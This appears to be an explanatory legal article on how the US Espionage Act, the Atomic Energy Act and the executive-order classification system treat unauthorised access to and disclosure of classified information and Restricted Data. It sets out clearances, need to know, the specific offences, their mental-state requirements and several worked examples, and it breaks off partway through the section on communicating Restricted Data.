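# How the US Espionage Act and Atomic Energy Act treat unauthorised access to classified information and Restricted Data

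## Classified information, Restricted Data and who may see them

The United States has no single law against revealing government secrets, unlike Britain, whose Official Secrets Act 1989 covers many classes of government information. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) describes a patchwork of American statutes, in which the charge depends on what the information was, who disclosed it, who received it and why. The two main ones are the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917, as the country entered the First World War, to protect information about the national defence, and the Atomic Energy Act, which protects information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the year after Hiroshima, and replaced it in 1954 with the version now in force.

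Presidents built the classification system, which operates alongside both Acts and labels information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. It rests mainly on executive orders, which are written presidential instructions to the executive branch. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first such order in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The Espionage Act, which people now associate with classification, had by then been law for 23 years.

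The two statutes and the classification system have different origins, so their rules do not match. An official can break the classification rules without committing a crime, and some crimes under the statutes involve papers that were never marked classified. Cases under both statutes raise the question of whether the law punishes seeing a secret without permission or only what a person then does with it. A clerk who opens a secret file out of curiosity, reads it, puts it back and tells no one has had unauthorised access. Whether she has also committed a crime depends on what kind of secret the file held and on her state of mind when she opened it.

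### Three overlapping categories

Information becomes *classified* through an official's decision. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for that decision. The official must have written authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must fall under one of eight subjects, which include military plans, intelligence sources and foreign relations. The official must also judge that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The expected harm sets the level, which is Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". A leaked document remains classified even if newspapers publish it. The order has remained in force through three changes of president. In August 2026, the Information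 Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system from within the National Archives, still treated it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

*National defence information* is a phrase in a criminal statute that Congress left undefined, and no official has to apply it to a document in advance. In 1941 the Supreme Court read it broadly to cover the armed forces and national preparedness more generally. Later courts added that the information must be "closely held", meaning that the government has kept it from the public. The jury decides, as a question of fact, whether a document qualifies. A classification stamp helps the prosecution because courts tend to defer to the executive's view of what matters to defence, but Mulligan and Elsea note that the Espionage Act can also protect information without a stamp.

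Congress defined *Restricted Data* by subject. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, it means "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category. The definition has no test of harm and does not require an official to review the information first. Quist notes two consequences in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. First, information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, a reading known as "born secret", so officials can release it but cannot create it. Second, the government need not own the information, so the work of a private person or company can qualify.

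Congress reached this unusual result partly because it could not find a narrower one. The first draft of the 1946 act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found that line hard to draw. They also doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. By Quist's account, the resulting controls went further than any that Congress had imposed before or has imposed since.

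Some invented examples show where the categories part company.

An official may well classify a diplomatic cable that records what a foreign minister said in confidence about a fishing dispute, because the executive order on classification covers foreign relations as well as defence. A prosecutor would have a hard time persuading a jury that the cable relates to the national defence, and it contains no Restricted Data.

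An engineer at a shipbuilder, who has no authority to classify anything, finds a flaw in a warship's radar and writes a memo about it. Obama's order requires her to protect the memo and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. During those 30 days the memo is not yet classified information, but it could already be national defence information, and selling it to a foreign navy could expose her to the same Espionage Act charges as selling a copy marked classified.

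If a retired physicist working at home from published books produces a workable design for a nuclear bomb, officials cannot classify it under the executive order, because the government neither owns nor controls it. But under the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the design is Restricted Data as soon as it exists.

A Top Secret report on the engine of a nuclear missile is classified and almost certainly concerns the national defence. It is not Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act's definition of "atomic weapon" excludes the means of propelling the device where that is a separable part. Drawings of the warhead on the same missile are Restricted Data.

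Most nuclear secrets fall into more than one category. A warhead drawing at a government laboratory is Restricted Data and relates to the national defence. It also carries a level such as Secret, although Obama's executive order on classification left its handling and declassification to the Atomic Energy Act. Another section of Title 42 of the U.S. Code provides two ways to remove data from the Restricted Data category. It gives the decisions to the old Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions have since passed to the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If publishing the data would pose no undue risk, they are declassified. If they relate mainly to the military use of atomic weapons, the nuclear authorities and the Defense Department can agree to remove them from the category and protect them as ordinary defence information. These data are called Formerly Restricted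 Data, a misleading name because they are still secret. Since 2013 the Energy and Defense departments have also been able to return weapon-design information to the Restricted Data category.

### Clearance, need to know and the nondisclosure agreement

Under Obama's order, a person may have access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the particular information.

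A clearance is a finding that a person is eligible for access. According to the Department of Energy (2022), applicants cannot nominate themselves; the department must first identify the job as one that requires access. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators check homes, schools, jobs, finances, foreign travel, police records and drug and alcohol use, and trained adjudicators weigh the results. Rejected applicants can appeal. The president sets these standards for most classified information, but Congress wrote the core of the standards for Restricted Data into *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, which requires an investigation of the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and a finding that access "will not endanger the common defense and security".

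Because of that separate legal footing, the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own clearances, called Q and L. Its *Personnel Security* (2022) sets out what each clearance gives access to.

| Clearance | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Confidential | None |
| Secret | Up to Secret | None |
| Top Secret | Up to Top Secret | None |
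| L | Up to Secret | Confidential only |
| Q | Up to Top Secret | All levels |

A Q clearance requires the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance, according to the Department of Energy's *Departmental Personnel Security FAQs*, and a recent Top Secret investigation will usually support a Q clearance without a new one. Yet a Q holder may read a Secret warhead drawing if the job requires it, while someone with only a Top Secret clearance may not, even though that person may read Top Secret war plans. Congress made an exception for service members, Defense Department employees and the department's contractors, who may see Restricted Data under the department's own security procedures if the department certifies that their duties require it.

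Need to know is the condition that outsiders most often overlook, and several of the prosecutions centre on people who had a clearance but no need to know. Obama's order defines it as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific information to carry out a lawful and authorised government function. In practice, the person holding the document makes this determination. Before handing it over, the holder must confirm the recipient's identity, their clearance and why their work requires that document. At the Department of Energy, nobody gets access solely because of their office, position or clearance. Members of Congress and federal judges are eligible there without a background investigation, but they too must need the information.

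The rule that people receive only the information their work requires is older than the statutes on nuclear secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, enforced it strictly, and scientists later complained about it. Quist traces it to 1940, when civilian science administrators applied it to researchers to convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret.

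An agency may waive the need-to-know requirement for historians, former presidents and vice-presidents, and people who once held senior policy posts by presidential appointment, but only if it finds in writing that the access is consistent with national security. Former appointees may then see only what they originated, reviewed, signed or received while in those posts. The order does not place this limit on former presidents and vice-presidents. The waiver allows people to consult the papers under safeguards but gives them no right to take the papers home, and the order forbids departing officials to remove classified information from the agency's control.

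The third condition is a signed nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312, in which the signer acknowledges that unauthorised disclosure can violate criminal statutes, including the Espionage Act. The signer also receives a security briefing. The agreement binds the signer, and prosecutors can show it to a jury years later if a defendant claims that he did not understand the rules.

A person can break these rules without leaking anything. Obama's order defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so an official can violate the order by leaving a safe open, even if no one looks inside. Employees and contractors face sanctions for knowing, wilful or negligent breaches. The order lists sanctions that an employer can impose: reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access. A clerk who has a clearance but no need to know,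 and who reads classified information out of curiosity, has plainly broken the order and may lose her job. To imprison her, the government would have to charge her under a statute, and it would usually have to prove something about her state of mind.

### What the defendant knew or intended

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a mental state, which is what the defendant must have known, believed or intended while doing it. The mental state is especially important in secrecy crimes because the acts are often ordinary, such as talking to colleagues, carrying papers home or forgetting to return them. One officer may take a folder home because it was caught up in a pile of other papers, while another may take the same folder to sell it. The exact words Congress chose for the mental state therefore decide many cases. Some offences require a purpose, some require that the defendant acted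 willfully, which in these cases usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, and at least one requires only gross negligence. The Supreme Court relied on the mental state requirement in 1941 when it upheld the Espionage Act against a claim that it was too vague. The Court considered a phrase as loose as "national defense" tolerable because the required state of mind had a "delimiting" effect on who could be guilty.

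Mental state is different from motive. A person who leaks a document to expose wrongdoing may still know that the disclosure is unlawful and could do harm. Mulligan and Elsea found that, as of 2023, no defendant had been acquitted on the ground that the public interest in the information justified an otherwise unlawful disclosure.

Prosecutors usually have to prove what someone knew through indirect evidence, such as the person's clearance and training. In the 2012 prosecution of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, the judge held that where the secret was spoken rather than on paper, the government had to show that the defendant had reason to believe its disclosure could cause harm. The judge added that, for a trained employee with access to classified information, a jury could largely infer this from the classification itself. Prosecutors have much less evidence to use against an outsider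 who has never had a clearance or attended a briefing. The clerk who only looked is also harder to prosecute, because the Espionage Act's basic offences of obtaining defence information require intent, or reason to believe, that the information will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, and that is hard to show from curiosity alone.

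## What the Espionage Act forbids

The Defense Secrets Act of 1911, Congress's first attempt to protect military information, applied to anyone who, without proper authority, obtained "knowledge of anything connected with the national defense to which he is not entitled" in or near a base, a government office or another defence site. This wording, which remained law for six years, was broad enough to cover a clerk who only looked at such information. The Act did not require any wish to harm the country. The maximum sentence was a year in prison, or ten years for someone who went on to pass the material to a foreign government.

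Congress gave the 1911 act only perfunctory debate, according to Edgar and Schmidt (1973), who traced the drafting of these laws through the congressional record in *The Espionage Statutes and Publication of Defense Information*. One congressman asked whether a tourist would commit a crime by taking a photograph that happened to include a military installation. A colleague replied that such a picture would not give away a defence secret. Most of the act, however, concerned gathering information, whether or not anyone passed it on.

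The Espionage Act of 1917 kept much of the 1911 wording, but for most of the gathering offences it newly required prosecutors to show that the defendant intended, or had reason to believe, that the information was "to be used" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. That requirement now protects a clerk who gathers information only out of curiosity. Congress did not add it to another offence carried over from 1911, passing defence material to a person "not entitled to receive it", and much of the later argument concerns that offence. President Woodrow Wilson also wanted power to control what newspapers printed about defence, but the House voted 184 to 144 to remove the provision.

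Before 1950, a person who held defence papers without authority committed no offence by keeping them unless an official asked for them back. Congress saw this as a gap and closed it that year. Members repeatedly mentioned Whittaker Chambers, a former Soviet courier who had kept State Department papers, and a Senate committee pointed out that officials could hardly demand papers if they did not know who had them. Justice Byron White quoted the committee's report at length in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The 1950 amendment split the old offence in two, with subsection (d) for lawful holders and a new subsection (e) for everyone else. It also added the word "information" to both subsections, which has caused more trouble than the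 amendment's sponsors expected.

### The offences in outline

The table lists the offences in section 793 of the federal criminal code (Title 18 of the U.S. Code), *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, and in the related sections 794 and 798. Under sections 793 and 798, a court may impose a fine, a prison term or both.

| Section | Act | Object | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
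|---|---|---|---|---|
| 793(a) | Entering, flying over or otherwise obtaining information about a defence site | Bases, government offices, laboratories, contractors' plants and similar places | Purpose of obtaining defence information, with intent or reason to believe that it is to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| 793(b) | Copying, taking, making or obtaining, or attempting to | Documents and other physical items connected with the national defence | Same as 793(a) | 10 years |
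| 793(c) | Receiving or obtaining, or agreeing or attempting to | Documents and other physical items connected with the national defence | Purpose of obtaining defence information, and knowledge or reason to believe that someone has broken or will break the espionage laws to get or dispose of the item; lawyers dispute whether 793(a)'s intent also applies | 10 years |
| 793(d) | Lawful holder passes material to someone not entitled to it, or keeps it after an official demand | Documents and other physical items, or information, relating to the national defence | Willfully; for information, also reason to believe that it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
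| 793(e) | Unauthorised holder passes material to someone not entitled to it, or keeps it, with or without a demand | Same as 793(d) | Same as 793(d) | 10 years |
| 793(f)(1) | Lawful holder lets material leave its proper place, reach the wrong person, or suffer loss, theft or destruction | Documents, other physical items or information relating to the national defence | Gross negligence | 10 years |
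| 793(f)(2) | Lawful holder fails to report such a removal, loss or theft promptly | Same as 793(f)(1) | Knowledge that it has happened | 10 years |
| 793(g) | Conspiring to commit any of the above, where one member takes a step towards it | As for the planned offence | Agreement to commit the offence | As for the planned offence |
| 794(a) | Delivering or communicating to a foreign government, party, force, agent or citizen, or attempting to | Documents, other physical items or information relating to the national defence | Intent or reason to believe that it is to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in listed cases |
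| 794(b) | In wartime, collecting, recording, publishing or communicating, or trying to elicit | Troop movements, military plans, defences and other information useful to the enemy | Intent that the enemy should receive it | Death |
| 794(c) | Conspiring to commit either 794 offence, where one member takes a step towards it | As for the planned offence | Agreement to commit the offence | As for the planned offence |
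| 798 | Communicating to an unauthorised person, publishing, or using against American interests | Classified information about codes and communications intelligence | Knowingly and willfully | 10 years |

Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 793 and 794, unless the offence is capital, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter. Before 1950, they had three years.

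### Obtaining, copying and receiving

Subsection (a) concerns places, including vessels, aircraft, forts, canals, mines, telegraph stations and research laboratories. Congress added research laboratories in 1950. The subsection also covers private premises where a contractor makes, repairs, stores or develops equipment for use in war. In wartime or a national emergency, the president can designate further sites. Edgar and Schmidt read the subsection as limited to people who enter such a place or obtain information while they are there.

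Subsection (b) covers physical items such as sketches, photographs, blueprints, models, documents and notes. A reporter who hears a secret from an official does not violate it, because he has obtained no physical item. Under both subsections, the prosecution must prove that the defendant sought defence information and that he intended, or had reason to believe, that it would be used to harm the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

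Subsection (c) applies to the person who receives an item. The mental state it requires is uncertain because it begins "for the purpose aforesaid", which refers back to subsection (a). Subsection (b) uses the same phrase but adds "and with like intent or reason to believe", which would be unnecessary if the phrase already included the harmful intent. Subsection (c) has no such addition, so on a strict reading a recipient who knows that his source broke the espionage laws is guilty even if he intends no harm.

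Edgar and Schmidt thought that the grammar and drafting history strongly supported the strict reading, but that apparently nobody in Congress had understood the provision that way. A senator in 1917 and a House committee in 1950 both took it to require wrongful intent. Edgar and Schmidt urged courts to do the same, while admitting that this was an "imaginative" reading of the text. Mulligan and Elsea describe subsection (c) both ways in the same report. In one passage it is enough that the recipient knew or should have known of the source's violation, and in another the intent requirement of subsections (a) and (b) also applies to (c). Edgar and Schmidt concluded that, under the strict reading, everyone who bought the *New York Times* in 1971 to read the Pentagon Papers had committed a crime if courts also read several other terms broadly.

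### Passing on and keeping

Subsections (d) and (e) each contain two offences: communicating defence material to someone not entitled to receive it, and keeping it from an official entitled to receive it. Attempting to communicate the material, or causing someone else to communicate it, also counts as the first offence.

The two subsections differ in how the defendant came to hold the material. An analyst who keeps a report her job entitles her to have commits a retention offence under (d) only if an authorised official demands it back and she willfully refuses. A person with unauthorised possession must hand the material over without being asked. The House committee chose "unauthorized" over "unlawful" so that prosecutors would not have to prove that the defendant had acquired the item illegally. A clearance does not determine which subsection applies, because the same employee may lawfully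 hold one file but have no authority to hold another.

Neither subsection defines who is "entitled" to receive defence information, and Edgar and Schmidt found no definition anywhere in federal law. If only a statute can entitle someone, very few officials are entitled to anything, but if everyone is entitled unless a statute forbids it, an ordinary citizen is as entitled as a general. The obvious source of a definition is the executive branch's rules on clearance and need to know. Mulligan and Elsea quote an appeals judge who wrote in 1988 that classification must be conclusive on a person's authority to possess or receive information, even though it is only evidence of whether disclosure could do damage.

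### Carelessness and conspiracy

Subsection (f) applies only to people who hold defence material lawfully or in trust. It is the only part of section 793 under which a person can commit a crime unintentionally, through gross negligence. In another context, the Supreme Court has described gross negligence as a failure to use "even a slight degree of care", which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone under subsection (f).

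The second half of the subsection punishes a holder who knows that material has gone missing and does not promptly tell a superior. Edgar and Schmidt saw self-incrimination as its main difficulty. An officer who reports that he left a file in a taxi may be confessing to the gross negligence that the first half punishes.

Under subsection (g), an agreement between two or more people to commit any of these offences becomes a crime once one of them acts to carry it out. Each member then faces the penalty for the planned offence, even if nobody passes on a secret. A further subsection requires anyone convicted under section 793 to forfeit whatever a foreign government paid for the crime.

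### Delivery to a foreign government

Section 794 covers what lawyers call classic spying. Section 794(a) requires a mental state close to that in 793(a), but the defendant must have communicated or delivered the material, directly or indirectly, to a foreign recipient, or tried to. Recipients include governments that the United States does not recognise, political factions, armed forces, and any "representative, officer, agent, employee, subject, or citizen" of these bodies or countries. Intent to help a foreign nation is enough, even without intent to injure the United States, so under the statute's wording a person who spies for an ally can be guilty.

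The maximum sentence is life imprisonment in most cases. A court can impose a death sentence under 794(a) only after one of two further findings, normally made by the jury. The first is that the offence led a foreign power to identify an American agent, who died as a result. The second is that the offence directly concerned a highly sensitive subject, such as nuclear weaponry, war plans, early warning systems, cryptographic information or a major weapons system.

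The wartime offence in 794(b) has no such restriction on the death penalty, but it requires the offender to intend that the information reach the enemy. It is also what remains of Wilson's plan to control the press. On Edgar and Schmidt's reading of the 1917 debates, a newspaper that prints the sailing dates of troopships violates it if the purpose is to inform the enemy, but not if the purpose is to satisfy its readers, even if the enemy reads the paper and sinks the ships.

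### Communications intelligence

Several shorter sections of the Espionage Act protect particular kinds of material. The U.S. Code's *Use of aircraft for photographing defense installations*, for example, carries a maximum of one year in prison. Section 798, the most important of them, protects classified information, which it defines as information that a government agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution for reasons of national security. A jury therefore does not have to decide, as it would under section 793, whether the material relates to the national defence.

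The section applies only to four subjects:

- codes and cryptographic systems, American or foreign;
- devices for cryptography or communications intelligence;
- the communications intelligence activities of any government;
- information obtained by intercepting a foreign government's communications, if the defendant knows that it came from there.

Congress passed the provision in 1950 and placed it in Title 18 the following year. According to the House committee report that White quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court case, existing laws either punished the disclosure of such secrets only on proof of intent to injure the United States or protected only diplomatic codes. An early draft would have covered all defence information from official sources, but Congress narrowed it to what the committee called "only a small category of classified matter". Outside that category and a few others, disclosing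 classified information is not a crime merely because the information is classified.

Commentators disagree about whether a disclosure must also be harmful. Section 798 punishes anyone who communicates the information to an unauthorised recipient, publishes it, or uses it "in any manner prejudicial to the safety or interest" of the country. Mulligan and Elsea apply the prejudice requirement to every disclosure. Edgar and Schmidt argued that knowingly doing one of the forbidden acts is enough, whatever the motive. The grammar supports Edgar and Schmidt, because "in any manner prejudicial" describes how someone uses information and fits awkwardly with communicating or publishing it. The committee also wanted to spare prosecutors from having to prove intent, which supports the same reading.

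Section 798 does not punish obtaining or keeping secrets, and it expressly allows people to give information to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it. Prosecutors bring few charges under the section. TRAC's *Disclosure of classified information*, a page of prosecution data from Syracuse University, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026.

### Documents and "information"

Subsections (d) and (e) divide defence material into two kinds. The first is a list of physical things, including documents, code books, photographs, instruments and notes. The second is "information relating to the national defense", which a clause beginning "which information" limits to what the holder "has reason to believe could be used" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. That clause is usually read as applying only to the second kind. Under that reading, someone who hands over a secret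 document can be guilty without proof that he had reason to think it could do harm, although the document must still relate to the national defence and he must still have acted willfully. If he passes on the same content by word of mouth, the prosecution must also prove that he had reason to think it could do harm.

The repetition of the word "information" supports this reading, and the Senate committee said in 1950 that the clause would modify only that word. White took the same view in 1971. His remarks were not binding, because nobody had charged the newspapers with a crime, but Justice Potter Stewart joined the opinion and two dissenting justices broadly agreed with it. Mulligan and Elsea cite two trial judges who also distinguished documents from information, in 2011 and 2012.

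Congress was less clear about what the clause covered. The House committee's report matched the Senate's in one place but in another appeared to apply the clause to all "material". The Library of Congress's research service told the bill's sponsor that the clause limited the subsections as a whole, so newspapers had nothing to fear. Edgar and Schmidt called this reading "indubitably wrong", but some members may have relied on it when they voted.

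Scholars and judges also disagree about how much the clause adds. The attorney general's draft had covered information "which could be used" for harm. The Senate committee inserted the reference to what the possessor has reason to believe so that the offence would require some guilty knowledge. Yet "could" is easier to satisfy than "is to be used" in subsections (a) and (b), because a person may have reason to believe that a fact could help an enemy without expecting anyone to use it that way. Edgar and Schmidt doubted that the clause added much, since information that could not help or harm anyone would hardly relate to the national defence. In a later prosecution of two lobbyists, a judge read it as a considerably stricter requirement, but other judges have since declined to follow him.

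The boundary between a document and information is blurred. An original government report is plainly a document. Edgar and Schmidt would also have counted a word-for-word copy, since it reveals the secret just as well, but nothing further. Their harder cases included a paraphrase on private notepaper, a reporter's write-up of an interview with an officer, and a soldier's letter home that reads "Dear Mother: Next month we invade Normandy". The list of physical things includes any "writing" or "note", so a prosecutor could argue that it covers all three. Edgar and Schmidt pointed out that an official might then commit no crime by describing a secret aloud, while the listener who kept notes of the conversation would, which is an odd result.

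### Willfulness and intent to harm

"Willfully" concerns the defendant's attitude to the law, whereas the intent in subsections (a) and (b) and section 794 concerns what will happen to the information. A leaker who believes he is helping his country can therefore act willfully without intending to harm it.

The 1950 House committee accepted this result for subsection (d). It explained in its report that "no showing of intent is necessary" because the subsection dealt with people in a close relationship with the government "which they seek to betray". That reasoning does not fit subsection (e), which applies to any private citizen, and the committee's report gave no other reason for leaving intent out there.

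To get round the problem, Edgar and Schmidt argued that courts should not treat a disclosure as willful if the person meant to start a public debate, discuss policy in private or satisfy someone's curiosity. They based this on a declaration in the 1950 act that nothing in it should limit freedom of speech or of the press. Congress had added the declaration in response to Senator Harley Kilgore's warning that the bill might turn practically every newspaper editor into a criminal. Under their reading, willfulness would have meant nearly the same as intent to harm, except that employees who sold secrets to companies could still be prosecuted.

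The proposal to read an intent requirement into subsections (d) and (e) addressed a real drafting failure, but it relied heavily on the word "willfully", and Congress had written such a requirement into (a) and (b) when it wanted one. Justice White read (d) and (e) as requiring only "willful and knowing conduct" for documents. The appeals court in the 1988 *Morison* case likewise upheld the conviction of an employee who had leaked to the press.

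### An engineer and one page

Suppose an engineer at a naval contractor has a Secret clearance and works on submarine sonar. One page in her project file gives how far away the sonar can detect another vessel. The page is classified Secret, and her job entitles her to read it.

If she copies the page to sell it to a foreign navy, she violates 793(b) as soon as she makes the copy. Once she delivers it, or tries to, she is also guilty under 794(a) and could go to prison for life. If she copies it to finish some work at home, 793(b) does not apply, because she has no reason to believe that anyone will use it for harm. But prosecutors could argue that she has no authority to possess a secret document at home, in which case 793(e) requires her to return it even if nobody asks. If her possession still counts as lawful, she commits the retention offence under 793(d) only if she refuses to give the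 page to an official who asks for it. Under either subsection, prosecutors must prove that she kept the page willfully, but not that she had reason to believe it could do harm.

Suppose instead that she copies nothing but tells a friend the detection range over dinner. Because she has passed on information rather than a document, the additional clause in 793(d) applies, and the government must show that she had reason to believe the figure could be used against the United States or for a foreign nation. Her training and the Secret marking would be strong evidence of that. The friend has received no document and so falls outside 793(c), though he risks a charge under 793(e) if he knowingly repeats the secret to someone else. If the friend is a foreign naval attaché and she has reason to believe that his navy will use the figure, the charge is 794(a), which treats documents and information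 alike. Edgar and Schmidt also asked what happens if someone reads a page aloud over the telephone. The statute does not make clear whether the speaker has communicated a document or only information.

Finally, suppose that the page belongs to another project, and that she reads it with no need to know its contents and puts it back. She has communicated nothing, so she has not committed the communication offences in subsections (d) and (e). Those subsections also punish retention, but she retains only a memory. Although the 1950 amendment extended the retention offence to "information", a person cannot hand back what she remembers, and Edgar and Schmidt concluded that the command to return information was "meaningless" for anything not in tangible form. Nothing has left its proper place through gross negligence.

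The remaining offences concern obtaining documents or information. A prosecutor might argue that she obtained a document when she took the page from the cabinet, or that she obtained information about a defence plant while standing inside it. Either argument requires proof that she intended the information to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would be. Messages from a foreign intelligence officer asking for the detection range could prove this, and her crime would then be complete before she told him anything. Without such evidence, the prosecution could show only that she was curious. Reading the page on a computer might leave a clearer record, but the computer-crime provision on classified information also requires that she willfully keep what she found or pass it on.

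## What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

If the engineer's page had described a nuclear warhead instead of a sonar, prosecutors could also have used the Atomic Energy Act. The Act has only a few secrecy offences, all briefly worded. Most carry heavier sentences than section 793 of the Espionage Act but require proof of a more culpable state of mind, and the main ones apply only to Restricted Data.

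### "All data"

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section (42 U.S.C. § 2014(y)) defines Restricted Data as "all data" on atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material for energy. It excludes data "declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category pursuant to section 2162".

Other definitions in the same list widen the first subject. "Atomic weapon" includes prototypes and test devices. "Design" means drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research and development data behind that information. Research and development includes "theoretical analysis", so a physicist's calculations can count as weapon design even if nobody builds the device.

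Restricted Data therefore includes all data on those subjects except what officials have removed from the category. No one has to place data in the category first. Lawyers infer from this that the data is "born secret", a phrase the Act does not use.

Much of the surrounding text supports them. The same list defines "defense information" as information in a category "determined by any Government agency authorized to classify information". Congress therefore knew how to make a category depend on an official's decision but did not do so for Restricted Data. Section 2162 directs officials to decide which data "within the definition of Restricted Data" they can safely publish, which implies that the data are in the category before anyone reviews them. The section's heading mentions classification, but its text only lets officials remove data from the category or, in some cases, restore data they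 removed earlier.

The first Atomic Energy Act worked the same way. Its 1946 definition also began with "all data", although it did not mention design. Quist concludes that nearly all information about atomic energy became Restricted Data "by operation of law". As a result, a document can contain Restricted Data without being marked as such. The Energy Department's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* is meant to help people recognise such documents.

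Parts of the Act favour openness. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, the nuclear authorities should permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, to allow the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" that progress requires. Another section bars them from restricting information unless this or another law gives them the power to do so. These provisions do not narrow the definition, but they make it harder to argue that Congress wanted everything it covers kept secret. The definition's third subject, for example, includes ordinary nuclear power, so a civilian industry can work openly only with data that officials have released.

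The definition also does not forbid anything by itself. The retired physicist who works out a bomb design at home may have produced Restricted Data, but having the idea is not a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove one of the offences below, each of which has its own mental state. Under the born-secret reading, the design can meet the first element of those offences, that the information is Restricted Data, even if no official has seen it. A federal court considered that reading in a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*.

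### Leaving the category

Section 2162 allows data to be removed from the Restricted Data category either by declassification or by transfer to the protection given to ordinary defence information. For data that relate mainly to the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department takes part in both decisions. If it and the nuclear authorities cannot agree on declassification, the president decides.

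Formerly Restricted Data, the military-use data that officials have removed from the Restricted Data category but not declassified, keep one special restriction. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* explains that they are still subject to the limits on sending Restricted Data to other countries and regional defence organisations. The government can share Formerly Restricted Data abroad only under a formal agreement for cooperation.

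The category mostly concerns how the armed forces would use nuclear weapons, but it has also held some very sensitive design information. In 2010, Andrew Weston-Dawkes of the Energy Department's classification office told an advisory board that it included data on "safing arming and fuzing", on controls over a weapon's use, and on hardening. *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, published in the Federation of American Scientists' Secrecy News, reports that officials had moved such data into the category so that the military and intelligence agencies could work with it. In August 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for power to move it back to Restricted Data, because the law made the transfer permanent.

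Congress granted the power to return transferred information to the Restricted Data category in January 2013. The nuclear authorities and the Defense Department must agree that the original need for the transfer has ended or diminished, that the information belongs under the stricter protection, and that restoring it serves national security. A parallel rule covers information about other countries' nuclear programmes, with the Director of National Intelligence taking the Defense Department's place. Neither rule covers data that officials have declassified outright.

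These transfers change which criminal law applies. Section 2014(y)'s definition of Restricted Data excludes data removed under section 2162, so the Act's Restricted Data offences do not cover Formerly Restricted Data. An officer who sells a Formerly Restricted document to a foreign government still commits a serious crime, but prosecutors would have to charge it under the Espionage Act. If officials had restored the contents to the Restricted Data category before the sale, both Acts would apply.

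### The offences in outline

The table sets out the Act's main secrecy offences, with the maximum penalty that each section states.

| Section | Act | Object | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone with possession, access or control communicates it to anyone, or attempts or conspires to | Documents, other physical items or information involving Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life, or a term of years, a $100,000 fine or both |
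| 2274(b) | Same as 2274(a) | Same as 2274(a) | Reason to believe that the data will be utilised to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 10 years, a $50,000 fine or both |
| 2275 | Anyone acquires it, or attempts or conspires to | Same as 2274(a) | Same as 2274(a) | Life, or a term of years, a $100,000 fine or both |
| 2276 | Anyone removes, conceals, tampers with, alters, mutilates or destroys it | Documents and other physical items involving Restricted Data, in use in certain nuclear work | Same as 2274(a) | Life, or a term of years, a $20,000 fine or both |
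| 2277 | A present or former insider communicates it to an unauthorised person, or anyone conspires to communicate or receive it | Restricted Data | Communicating knowingly, with knowledge or reason to believe that the data are Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for some of these crimes, and Congress abolished that penalty in 1969. Congress raised most of the fines in 1999. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, it set the fine under 2274(b) at $500,000, five times the fine for the more serious offence in 2274(a). A year later, Congress cut the 2274(b) fine to $50,000 and backdated the change.

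Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276, while the general federal time limit applies to section 2277. The FBI investigates suspected crimes under the Act. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and must first advise the nuclear authorities. Until 1990, charges under the more serious sections also needed the Attorney General's express direction.

### Communicating Restricted Data

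Section 2274 avoids some of the Espionage Act's drafting problems. It applies to anyone who has the material "lawfully or unlawfully", so prosecutors do not have to decide whether a defendant held it lawfully or without authorisation, as subsections (d) and (e) of section 793 require. It treats documents and information alike. The recipient can be "any individual or person", which includes companies, foreign governments and the defendant's own colleagues, so nobody has to decide who is "entitled" to receive the secret. A spy who gives a warhead drawing to an American accomplice can therefore face a life sentence under 2274(a), even if the drawing never reaches a foreign official.

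The section separates crimes from ordinary business mainly by the person's mental state. A weapons designer who shows a drawing to a colleague communicates Restricted Data, but without the intent or belief that the section requires.

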